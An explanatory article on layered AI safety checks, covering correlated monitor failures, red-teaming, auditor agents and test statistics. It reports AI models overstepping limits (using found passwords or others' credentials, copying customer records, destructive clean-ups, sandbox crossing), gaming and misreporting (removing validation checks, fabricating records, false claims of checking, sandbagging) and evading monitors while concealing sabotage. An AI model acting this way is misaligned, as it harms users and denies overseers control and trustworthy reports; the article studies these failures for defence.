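# Layered safety checks at AI companies: how red-teaming, behaviour monitoring and transparency work together

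## What is defence in depth, and which checks does it combine?

Defence in depth means protecting a system with several safeguards, called checks or layers, so that safety does not depend on any one of them. Companies that build advanced AI models have adopted it because each of their methods for keeping a model safe sometimes fails.

Three kinds of check matter most here. Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to find its failures before they do harm. Monitoring means examining a model's activity during training or use and flagging what looks dangerous. Transparency covers reading a model's reasoning and internal workings, letting outsiders audit the company, and publishing what the company finds. Engineers developed the idea of layering such checks long before AI, and the conditions they attached to it still apply.

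### From trenches to reactors

The phrase "defence in depth" comes from the First World War. Cowan's *The Introduction of New German Defensive Tactics in 1916–1917* describes how the German army adopted new defensive tactics in late 1916 in response to the crisis of the Somme. Armies stopped relying on a single front line and built connected trenches and strong points far to the rear. Lone Sentry's *WW2 German Tactical Doctrine*, a Second World War description of the same army's methods, lists limiting how far the enemy can penetrate as one purpose of a position in depth. The design assumes that some attackers will get past the first obstacle.

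Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces how the metaphor entered engineering in the NRC's *Defense in Depth*. The people responsible for the wartime plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, feared a violent release of radiation and set up several "lines of defense": trained operators, sealed fuel rods, shielding walls, and backup cooling and power. They also had a second backup shutdown system, which would have wrecked the reactor to save its operators. By 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission was arguing that the destruction of a reactor core would not endanger the public unless "two additional lines of defense were also breached" (quoted in NRC, 2016). The term "defense in depth" seems to have appeared at Hanford in 1958, and the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, applied it to civilian reactors in a letter to Congress in 1965.

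*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the mature nuclear version. It has five levels, and each later level comes into play when the one before it fails. Careful design and construction prevent abnormal operation. Control and surveillance systems detect and correct failures. Dedicated safety systems contain the accidents that the designers anticipated. Accident management limits accidents that the designers did not anticipate. Off-site emergency response reduces the harm once radioactive material has escaped.

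The advisory group attached conditions to this scheme, and AI companies face versions of all of them. Prevention comes first, because a plant behaves less predictably once it has left normal conditions. The levels should be independent, because a fire or an earthquake can both start an accident and disable the equipment meant to deal with it. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several checks fail together. The presence of other layers does not justify running the plant with one missing. An AI company that skipped a check because it had four more would be breaking this last condition.

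### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from the psychologist James Reason. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) discussed medical mishaps and objected to explaining accidents by individual carelessness. He pointed out that the best people often make the worst mistakes, and that the same circumstances tend to provoke similar errors whoever is on duty. He wanted hospitals to look instead at their defences, which he drew as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, each with holes in it.

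*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* explains how defence in depth works by picturing the barriers between a hazard and a patient as slices of cheese. Every barrier has unintended weaknesses, or holes, which open and close at random. A hazard that passes through one barrier is usually stopped by the next, but harm follows when the holes happen to line up. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020), Reason developed this simple drawing in steps over ten years, with direct influence from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall.

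In Reason's picture, the holes line up by chance. That part fits AI poorly, because a person trying to misuse a model will look for a hole on purpose and try again after each failure.

### How the idea reached AI

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, applied Reason's model to AI companies and named five layers that a company could combine:

- safety culture, in which staff treat safety as an aim of their work rather than a constraint on it;
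- red teaming, which assesses a system's weaknesses and ways of failing;
- anomaly detection, which picks out unexpected behaviour and unusual patterns of use;
- information security, which protects models and company systems from theft and tampering;
- transparency, which makes a system's inner workings clear enough for others to oversee it.

The list mixes software, such as anomaly detection, with safety culture, which is a property of a whole company and affects how well every other layer works. The reasoning behind the list matters more than its exact contents. Modern AI models learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Hendrycks and his co-authors observe that such systems are neither perfectly accurate nor highly reliable, and that even their designers struggle to explain them. They conclude that a company should try to eliminate accidents and also make sure that an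 accident does not grow into a catastrophe. Their support for this is an analogy with reactors, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, not a measurement of how well the five layers work together in an AI company.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to an official statement on defence in depth. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it, although the independent writers controlled the text and no government is bound by it. The report defines defence in depth as multiple independent and overlapping layers, so that if one fails the others still work. It compares this to protection against infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing each fail sometimes but together cut the risk substantially. For an AI product, it suggests a model trained to behave safely, filters on inputs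 and outputs, and monitors on the product's content. It also counts measures outside the company, such as controls on the materials someone would need for a biological attack.

They claim only that layers can offer much stronger protection, mainly against accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and less against broad social effects such as lost jobs. The case for layering rests largely on the lack of an alternative. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single safety technique guarantees enough safety, so combining techniques is better than waiting for one extremely dependable one, though how much the combination helps depends on whether its parts fail together.

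### What the checks examine

Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and other data. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat high-scoring behaviour. The score may come from people's ratings or an automatic test, and a model can learn to get high scores without doing what its developers intended.

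An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, for example by running code, reading the output and deciding what to run next. Developers usually place an agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what it can reach. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

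Companies do most red-teaming before release and repeat it as models and attacks change. A red team can change its approach after seeing how a particular model responds, whereas a static evaluation is a fixed set of tasks that developers rerun on each new model and score against set criteria. Some companies now give part of the red-teaming to an auditor agent, an AI system that searches for ways to make another model misbehave and adapts as it goes. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make both red-teaming and static evaluations less reliable, because the model may behave better in a test than it would with real users. Bengio and colleagues report that evaluation awareness has become more common.

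Monitoring takes place during training and use. A monitor may look for known signs of trouble, such as a request for help with a weapon. Anomaly detection instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it, so it doesn't need a list of known faults. Both kinds of detector can be judged by their recall, which is the share of real problems they flag, and their false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases they wrongly flag. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 dangerous sessions and flags 1 in 100 harmless ones has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. In a service with a million harmless sessions a day, it would raise 10,000 false alarms a day for somebody to deal with.

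Transparency applies throughout a model's life, and some of its methods give monitors information to check. A monitor can read the model's chain of thought or use an activation probe, a small classifier that scores the model's internal numerical activity for a property such as deception. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, while interpretability refers to methods that explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Other forms of transparency concern the company. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the company with access to its internal systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and outsiders can examine it for weak steps.

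| Family | When it acts | What it examines | What must follow to avert harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Mostly before release, then at intervals | Behaviour under deliberate pressure | The company repairs the fault or delays release |
| Monitoring | During training and use | Activity of models and users | A person or an automatic rule stops the activity in time |
| Transparency | Throughout | Reasoning, internal workings, company conduct | Someone with authority acts on the information |

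### Finding a fault and preventing harm

Red-teaming, monitoring and transparency mostly detect or explain problems. A red team's report, for example, prevents a problem only if someone fixes the fault it describes. Other safeguards prevent problems directly, such as a sandbox that blocks network access, training that teaches a model to refuse, a filter that blocks an answer, or a rule that limits who may use a powerful model.

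*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which concerns AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, distinguishes prevention, detection, mitigation, isolation and recovery. It adds that safeguards form a safety architecture only when the connections between them are explicit. An alarm has to reach a person or system with the authority to intervene while there is still time to act. The same monitor can therefore count as prevention if it checks each command before the command runs and can refuse it, or as detection if it reads the records a day later, when it can only help the company find out what happened.

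The checks also guard against different problems. Misuse means a person using a model for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues note that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Misbehaviour means the model acting harmfully when no user asked it to. Mistakes by the company include a badly configured sandbox, an alert that nobody reads, or a release that goes ahead despite evidence against it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Challenger space shuttle, which NASA launched despite signs of potentially fatal flaws.

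A check against one of these may be useless against another. For example, a filter on users' requests won't stop a model from misbehaving while it carries out an innocent request. Outside scrutiny is most useful against company mistakes, because the staff who make them often run the other checks too.

### One agent and what each check could reveal

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in the company's billing software. The agent has permission to edit one project and run its tests. Its sandbox blocks the internet but, through an oversight, still allows connections to the company's own servers, and somebody has left a password for the live customer database in a settings file. The agent finds that the test fails because it lacks realistic data. Although nobody asked it to touch the database, it uses the password, copies some customer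 records into the project, and reports that the test now passes.

A static evaluation before release would probably have missed the tendency. If it scored only whether tests passed, this run would have received full marks. A red team could have caught the tendency by leaving a password within reach and watching whether the agent used it, provided that somebody thought of that situation and the model did not recognise it as a trap. Red-teamers could also have found the open connection by attacking the sandbox itself. The open connection was the company's fault, and closing it would have stopped the agent whatever its inclinations.

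Once the agent is at work, a monitor can check the commands it runs. Reading a settings file is ordinary in programming, but logging in to a customer database during a test repair is unusual. Anomaly detection might flag the login, unless other agents had been doing the same for weeks and the detector had learned to treat it as normal. The agent's chain of thought could reveal its motive. If the agent wrote that real records would make the test pass, that would be more informative than the login alone, but the agent may not write this down. An activation probe for deception might be triggered when the agent doesn't mention the database in its final message, but it might not, since an agent can exceed its permissions without deceiving anyone.

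If the engineer who asked for the repair checks only that the test passes, she sees the least of all. She could find the copied records in the project, but they look like test data.

Embedded assessors with access to the company's records could count how many agents had used that password, find out whether a monitor had raised an alarm, and ask who received it. Readers of the next system card would learn of the incident only if the company chose to include it, and by then the customer records would have been in the billing project for months.

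## How much protection does each extra check add?

Suppose a company has three checks, any of which could have caught the coding agent copying customer records, and each misses 10 per cent of such episodes. If their misses are independent, each additional check catches nine-tenths of what the earlier ones missed. The miss rates multiply, so 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of harmful episodes, or one in a thousand, get past all three checks.

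How much protection each extra check adds depends heavily on whether the checks fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, by Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, gives an extreme case of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in ten billion. A single technique ten times as reliable as any of them would still fail one time in a hundred. But if the ten techniques fail in exactly the same circumstances, they fail together one time in ten, and the last nine add no protection.

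### What the first check missed

The multiplication rule needs one change before it holds in general. For any two checks A and B,

P(A and B both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

A third check adds another factor, the probability that it misses a problem given that A and B both missed it. In their reliability engineering lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen use this identity to define two components as dependent when the failure of one changes the probability that the other has failed.

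The protection a second check adds depends on its miss rate over the cases the first check missed, but checks are usually scored on their miss rate over all test cases. If checks A and B each miss 10 per cent of all cases, but B misses 60 per cent of those A missed, adding B lowers the joint miss rate from 10 per cent to 6 per cent. It would fall to 1 per cent if their misses were independent. The cases A missed are hard to study because a test set contains few of them and a company often doesn't know about the ones that happened in real use.

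Checks can miss the same cases because one cause disables several of them, or because some problems are hard for any check to detect. These two situations require different calculations of how much protection an extra check adds.

### When one cause disables several checks

K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach to common-cause failure across industries. It divides a component's failures into those with separate causes and those with a shared cause that makes all the redundant components fail together. The factor β is the share with a shared cause.

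Fleming's model concerns the rate at which equipment breaks down, but it adapts easily to checks. If each of n checks has a miss rate q, then approximately

P(all n miss) = βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

Suppose each check misses 10 per cent of problems, and a fifth of those misses have a common cause that defeats every check. Each check then misses 2 per cent of problems for the common reason and 8 per cent for separate reasons. Two checks together miss 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264, or about 2.6 per cent. Three miss 0.02 + 0.08³, or about 2.05 per cent, and four miss about 2.00 per cent. More checks cannot bring the rate below 2 per cent. A company would do better to keep two checks and halve the share of misses with a common cause, which would bring the joint miss rate to about 1.8 per cent.

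Engineers often estimate β from checklists. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, gives values of 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that process their signals. An older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, gives 30 per cent when every factor is at its worst. A β of a fifth is therefore pessimistic by industrial standards. The scores behind these checklists are partly guesswork, though, and the checklists were not designed for AI.

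The slides distinguish the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, the shared feature that exposes all the components to that cause. Their examples include using the same software, staff, procedures or location. In the billing case, the company's logging system might have failed to record database logins. A monitor, an anomaly detector and a later auditor who all relied on those records would then have missed the same login. The company could address the root cause by making the logging more reliable, or reduce the coupling by giving one check a separate source of information.

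In this simplified model, the common cause defeats every check, but a real one might defeat two and leave the third working. A check that escapes the common cause lowers the risk below the 2 per cent floor, so it can add more protection than several accurate checks that don't escape it.

### When some failures are hard for every check

Checks can also miss the same cases even when they share no software, staff or records. In an invented example, the model does not try to hide anything in 95 per cent of a company's harmful episodes, and each check misses 10 per cent of these. In the other 5 per cent, the model conceals what it has done, and each check misses 90 per cent. Within each group, the checks miss episodes independently of one another.

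Each check's overall miss rate is 0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14, or 14 per cent. If the checks were independent, three together would miss 0.14³, or about 0.27 per cent. They actually miss 0.95 × 0.10³ + 0.05 × 0.90³ = 0.0374, or 3.7 per cent, nearly fourteen times as many. The model has concealed its conduct in 97 per cent of the episodes that get past all three.

The conditional miss rates explain the gap. Each check misses 14 per cent of all episodes, but the second misses 36 per cent of those the first missed, and the third misses 75 per cent of those the first two missed. The checks are equally good overall, but the episodes left for the third to catch are much harder.

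| Number of checks | Independent misses, 10% each | A fifth of misses share one cause, 10% each | Some failures concealed, 14% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.64% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% | 3.3% |

The theory behind this example comes from software testing. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) gives every possible fault its own difficulty, the probability that a given method fails to find it. It proves that two runs of the same method both miss a fault more often than they would if their misses were independent, unless every fault is equally hard to find. The joint miss rate equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. In the invented example, the square is 0.0196 and the variance is 0.0304, which add up to the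 5 per cent that both checks miss.

For two different methods, the covariance of their difficulties takes the place of the variance. It is positive when the same faults are hard for both methods, and negative when the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other. Two sufficiently different methods can therefore miss fewer faults together than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) report in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that researchers have achieved this in fault-finding, though only in an experiment.

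The same reasoning can favour a check that looks poor when tested alone. Suppose the company in the example already has two checks and replaces its planned third with a detector designed to catch concealment. The detector misses half of the ordinary episodes but only 20 per cent of the concealed ones. Its overall miss rate is 48.5 per cent, against 14 per cent for the check it replaces. Yet the three checks together miss 1.3 per cent of episodes instead of 3.7 per cent.

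### How often do checks really fail together?

In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson found that when separate teams wrote the same program, their versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Software engineers had hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to write, defend and test software, attributes the shared failures to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard parts of a program.

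That paper also describes two recent studies of AI-written programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the original experiment with 48 programs from 23 models and again found substantial joint failure. Nogueira and colleagues, working with twelve models and 224 problems, found that a majority vote among five programs gave less than half the gain in reliability that it would have given if the programs had failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites a finding that, across many pairs of models, errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which should worry anyone who plans to check one advanced model with another.

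Monitors that are themselves AI models also seem to fail together, although checking a program is a different job from writing one. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested several monitors on 560 agent actions that a monitor should block. Two AI monitors each missed 10.5 per cent of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2 per cent. If their misses were independent, that overlap would be 1.1 per cent. In the beta-factor model, the result corresponds to a β of a little under one half, far above the industrial range for sensors. Yang also paired one of these monitors with fixed text-matching rules, which missed 13.4 per cent alone. The monitor and the rules both missed 1.3 per cent of the actions, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent.

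This supports choosing checks that work in different ways, but Yang notes limits to the evidence. The statistical tests did not establish that the rules and the AI monitors fail independently, and no attacker was adapting to the checks. The rules missed more than half of the dangerous actions in one set of cases they did not cover. Yang also could not determine how much of the AI monitors' joint failure came from hard cases, as estimates ranged from 32 to 62 per cent depending on the method of calculation.

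Extra checks also add false alarms. If each monitor flags 1 per cent of harmless sessions, independently of the others, three monitors together flag almost 3 per cent. In the beta-factor example, the third monitor would increase false alarms by almost half but reduce misses only from 2.6 to 2.05 per cent.

### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

For most safety techniques, nobody has figures like Yang's. Dung and Mai argued from existing research to try to work out where failures would coincide. They considered seven alignment techniques, which are methods meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, and seven conditions that might defeat them. For each technique, they assessed whether each condition was a failure mode, meaning a condition in which the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety.

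The seven conditions are:

- cost, where developers are unwilling or unable to pay for the technique, in money or in lost performance;
- capability, where AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- deception, where a model learns early in its development to pretend that it shares its developers' aims;
- collusion, where AI systems cooperate to defeat the technique;
- emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas;
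- hard evaluation, where judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- bad generalisation, where good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their detailed arguments give these results:

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Training rewards the outputs that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation |
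| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI system rates the outputs against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation, bad generalisation; cost is unclear |
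| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal activity linked to a concept such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions without pursuing goals | Cost, capability; collusion is unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the result | Cost, deception, collusion, bad generalisation |

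The three techniques at the top are the easiest to add to current training methods, but they share five failure modes. A company that used all three would have much less protection than three independent techniques would give. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' shared training process and their shared assumption that judging an output is easier than producing it. Debate and representation engineering complement each other far better, because almost none of the conditions that could defeat one would defeat the other. The exception is bad generalisation, which could defeat six of the seven techniques.

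Dung and Mai's summary table rates iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion, but their detailed discussion describes it as possibly prone to both. They go on to name it as one of the two techniques with the fewest failure modes, although by their detailed arguments it has four, twice as many as representation engineering.

A table of this kind shows that a condition could defeat two techniques, but not how likely the condition is or how often both would fail in the same case, so nobody could calculate a β from it. Some overlap was also bound to appear, because Dung and Mai deliberately looked for general failure modes that wide and diverse groups of techniques may share. They describe the analysis as exploratory and uncertain, and it is best read as a list of places to look for joint failures.

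The seven techniques Dung and Mai study overlap little with red-teaming, monitoring and transparency. They set aside monitoring, adversarial evaluation and governance to concentrate on training and design. Only representation engineering comes close, because it starts by reading a model's internal activity, as an activation probe does, although it then changes that activity. A company therefore can't use their results to judge whether its red team and its monitors miss the same things. If anything, the three families have more varied methods than the seven techniques do, and Dung and Mai call the approaches they left out promising additions to a layered defence.

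Some of the conditions carry over. Collusion would threaten a setup where one AI model monitors another. Deception combined with evaluation awareness could weaken both a red-team exercise and a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning. A company could draw up the same kind of table for its own checks in an afternoon, but finding evidence for the entries would be hard.

### Attackers look for the gaps

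The calculations so far are based on harmful episodes drawn at random from a large population, but somebody who wants to misuse a model can try many times. If three checks together miss 0.1 per cent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a thousand attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one success. The attacker can then repeat whatever worked. The 0.1 per cent figure no longer applies to that attack, which succeeds every time until the company finds and closes the gap.

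*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) reports that an attack designed for layered defences usually got through a set of filters that had stopped every conventional attack using the same dangerous requests.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that probability applies to security, although some people reject it because attacks are deliberate. An attacker's intention explains how a failure comes about, but the system's owner still doesn't know who will attack, how, or when an attack will next succeed. Probability can express that uncertainty as a degree of belief, even when the event is unique. They accept that estimates will sometimes be poor. There is plenty of data to extrapolate from on vandalism by large crowds, but almost none on a single attack by a hostile government.

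Littlewood and Strigini also answer the claim that an attacker who can beat one defence can beat two. This is a good argument against using two copies of the same defence, but a weaker one against combining different defences. They recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. The specialist detector in the invented example works on this principle.

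This reply supports layering, which McKenzie and colleagues also still consider sound, but it does not justify relying on miss rates measured on ordinary test cases. A company that wants to know how its checks would perform against a determined attacker has to test them together against people who are trying to beat them all. It also has to count the time it takes to notice a successful attack and close the gap, because the attacker can keep using the gap until then. The same caution applies to a model that conceals its behaviour, since its misconduct will tend to occur where the checks are weakest.

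### Disasters that begin in the organisation

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) studied past disasters for lessons that AI developers have not learned. They object that the Swiss cheese model assumes random failures, when the real hazards come from the structure of the whole system, including its managers, incentives and deadlines. Organisations often multiply the failure probabilities of individual components, get a very small number and then ignore the risk. The researchers think this calculation gives a false sense of control.

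Their account of Silicon Valley Bank shows how this can happen even when a check works. The bank's risk department ran a stress test and found that the bond portfolio was vulnerable to rising interest rates. The department responded by changing core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. Better recall would not have helped, because the stress test had already detected the problem.

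The criticism is partly compatible with the beta-factor model. Pressure to release a product early can shorten the red-teaming, leave alerts unread and keep outside auditors waiting, which would make it a common cause like any other. Engineers already allow for some of this. In the Humphreys checklist, operating procedures carry the most weight, more than the physical separation of the equipment.

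But part of the criticism still holds. Kroll and colleagues point out that accidents can happen when every component works as designed. Their example is Chernobyl, where by their account investigators found no specific component failure. The same could happen at an AI company. For example, a red team might report a fault, and the monitoring team might stop looking for it because they expect a repair. Meanwhile, the engineers might postpone the repair because they believe the monitor will catch any misuse. Each team would have acted reasonably on what it knew, but the company would have no protection against the fault. A miss rate for each check, or even for the combination on test cases, would not reveal this problem.

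Kroll and colleagues note that organisations with strong safety records may use overlapping responsibilities so that people can check one another's work, while watching for the new coordination problems this creates. One such problem arises when a company adds a human reviewer behind an automatic system. People who watch a machine that is usually right tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing. A reviewer who catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions alone may catch far fewer once a monitor has approved them first. The calculations above, in which another check can never raise the joint miss rate, do not account for this effect. Kroll and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a person in 2018, when neither the automated system nor the safety driver prevented the collision.

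## What does red-teaming find, and what does it miss?

A red team can prove that a fault exists by producing it. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the system has no faults, and it is hard to work out how weak.

### From a threat to a repaired fault

Suppose the company in the billing case red-teams its coding agent before releasing the next version. The team starts by choosing a threat specific enough to test. It asks "Will the agent use a password that nobody told it to use?" because "Is the agent safe?" is too vague. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends the same approach in *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports that Anthropic wants developers to begin with a clearly defined question and to bring in specialists, such as biologists or psychologists, who know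 which situations are realistic and what a good response would be.

The team then decides what access its testers get. Testers who use the finished product, with its filters and monitors switched on, learn what an outsider could achieve. Switching the filters off shows how the model itself behaves, which matters because a filter may fail, but it is also riskier. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic warned that a model running without its usual safeguards might probe beyond the test environment. After incidents of its own, the company temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to the web-search tests that still needed a connection.

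The testers leave a password within the agent's reach, then vary the task, the deadline and the wording of the access rules until the agent misuses the password or they run out of time.

If the agent misuses the login, the testers have to confirm the failure. The instructions might have seemed to permit using it, or an automatic grader might have misread the record, so someone reruns the scenario and reads what happened. When an audit produces a striking result, Anthropic's alignment researchers also ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

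The company could then close the open connection to the database. That would block this route at once, but the agent would still tend to use the next password it found. Further training might change that tendency, or might only teach the agent to avoid this one scenario. The retest should therefore include variations that the people making the repair have never seen. It should also include ordinary work, because an agent that refused to open any settings file would pass the password test but be useless to programmers.

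OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that staff saw during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The evaluations before deployment had not captured them. The company paused access, built new evaluations from these failures and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access.

### Experts, attack programs and auditor agents

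Human experts can judge whether a model's answer would work in practice. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes an exercise with specialists in viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report, with this model or earlier ones, scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. A tester without training in biology would probably have missed these weaknesses and overestimated the danger. Experts are scarce, though, and 16 people can try only a few approaches.

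Automated attack programs can send thousands of prepared or AI-written requests and repeat them on every new model. They cover variations on known attacks well, but they depend on another program to judge the answers, and that program may miss a dangerous one.

An auditor agent combines some of the scale of a program with some of a person's ability to follow up a lead. In a typical design, the auditor is an AI model that receives a description of the behaviour to look for. It writes the target model's instructions, plays the user and invents the output of any tools the target tries to use. If the target refuses or says the situation looks like a test, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.

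In December 2026, OpenAI reported what its auditor agents had found. The company gives them considerable computing power and lets them change tasks and environments in response to what the target does. They found models that:

- used other people's credentials to complete a task;
- removed validation checks that were blocking progress;
- tried to cross the boundary of a sandbox to recover lost data;
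- fabricated replacement records without telling the user.

The first of these is almost exactly the billing case. OpenAI lists all four as instances and does not give rates. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) notes that such results depend on the auditors' access and resources and do not show how often the problem occurs in real work.

Researchers can measure how much auditor agents miss by planting faults for them to find. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in 2025, an agent that searched for a hidden goal in a model trained to have one succeeded in 42 per cent of attempts. Another, which held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Today's agents run on stronger models and may do better, but the models they test have also become more capable.

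### Searching for faults and measuring them

A static evaluation shows whether a new model is better or worse than the last one on a known problem, but it will not reveal a problem that nobody has written a task for.

An adversarial search can discover a failure but is a poor way to compare models. Anthropic's alignment researchers advise caution about the failure rates from their own audits, because the search deliberately looks for interesting failures and the scenarios often include details tailored to the models the auditors were working with. If an audit scenario makes model A fail in 30 of 100 runs and model B in 10, model B may fail more often in a different scenario. Neither number estimates how often customers will see the failure.

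The two methods can therefore produce results that seem to conflict for the same model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that testers pushed the model to evade the company's monitors. Astra remained undetected when it deliberately underperformed in evaluations, and it sometimes evaded monitors while carrying out sabotage the testers had requested. In the company's alignment evaluations overall, Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate security and safety restrictions. These results are compatible because the adversarial tests established what Astra could do under instruction, while the overall evaluations estimated what it tends to do.

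OpenAI turns confirmed audit findings into static evaluations. It then routinely tests every later model for faults that took an auditor agent days to find.

### What two sets of testers found in GPT-5.6

Government testers can look for dangers that a company has less reason to pursue. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has developed tests that simulate a model's work inside an AI company to see whether it would sabotage research into AI safety. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that companies increasingly use models for this research, and that a model that quietly damaged it could make future models less safe in ways that are hard to detect. AISI shared early results in November 2025 and has since expanded the tests.

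Forkast, a trade news outlet, reports AISI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 76 per cent of the runs in which the model actively continued a sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. That figure does not measure how often the model sabotages anything, which could be rare. AISI also saw evidence that the model anticipated how people might monitor it and took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid those checks.

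OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that Sol and a sister model, Terra, could find software vulnerabilities and write parts of the code needed to exploit them. They could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help, and OpenAI judged both to be below its highest cybersecurity risk level. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. According to Forkast, the card's examples include the model running a destructive clean-up on three virtual machines the user had not named, claiming to have checked an equation when it had not, and using saved login details without authorisation.

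These examples remain valid whatever else the testers missed. The finding about complete attacks is weaker evidence because it depends on the testers' effort and skill. Another team with more time might have got further.

### How much does a clean result rule out?

Statistics puts a limit on what a clean result can show even when the testing is perfect. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time, and each of n trials is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that probability drops to 5 per cent:

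(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 per cent.

| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
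| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes ten thousand trials without a failure could still fail 300 times in a million uses. That rate might be acceptable for rude replies, but not for help with a biological weapon. Ruling out a much lower rate would take many more trials, and few companies could have experts read three million answers.

The rule also depends on testers recognising every failure. If a grader notices only half of them, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, so after 10,000 trials with no recorded failures, the true rate could be as high as 600 in a million.

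Recall matters even more when a company wants to know whether a model has any hidden fault. Suppose the company initially puts the chance of a fault at 20 per cent, and its audit would find the fault 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8), or about 7 per cent. If the audit would find the fault only 42 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 13 per cent. The 2025 auditing agents achieved these recall figures on planted faults, and a fault that arose by accident in training may be harder to find.

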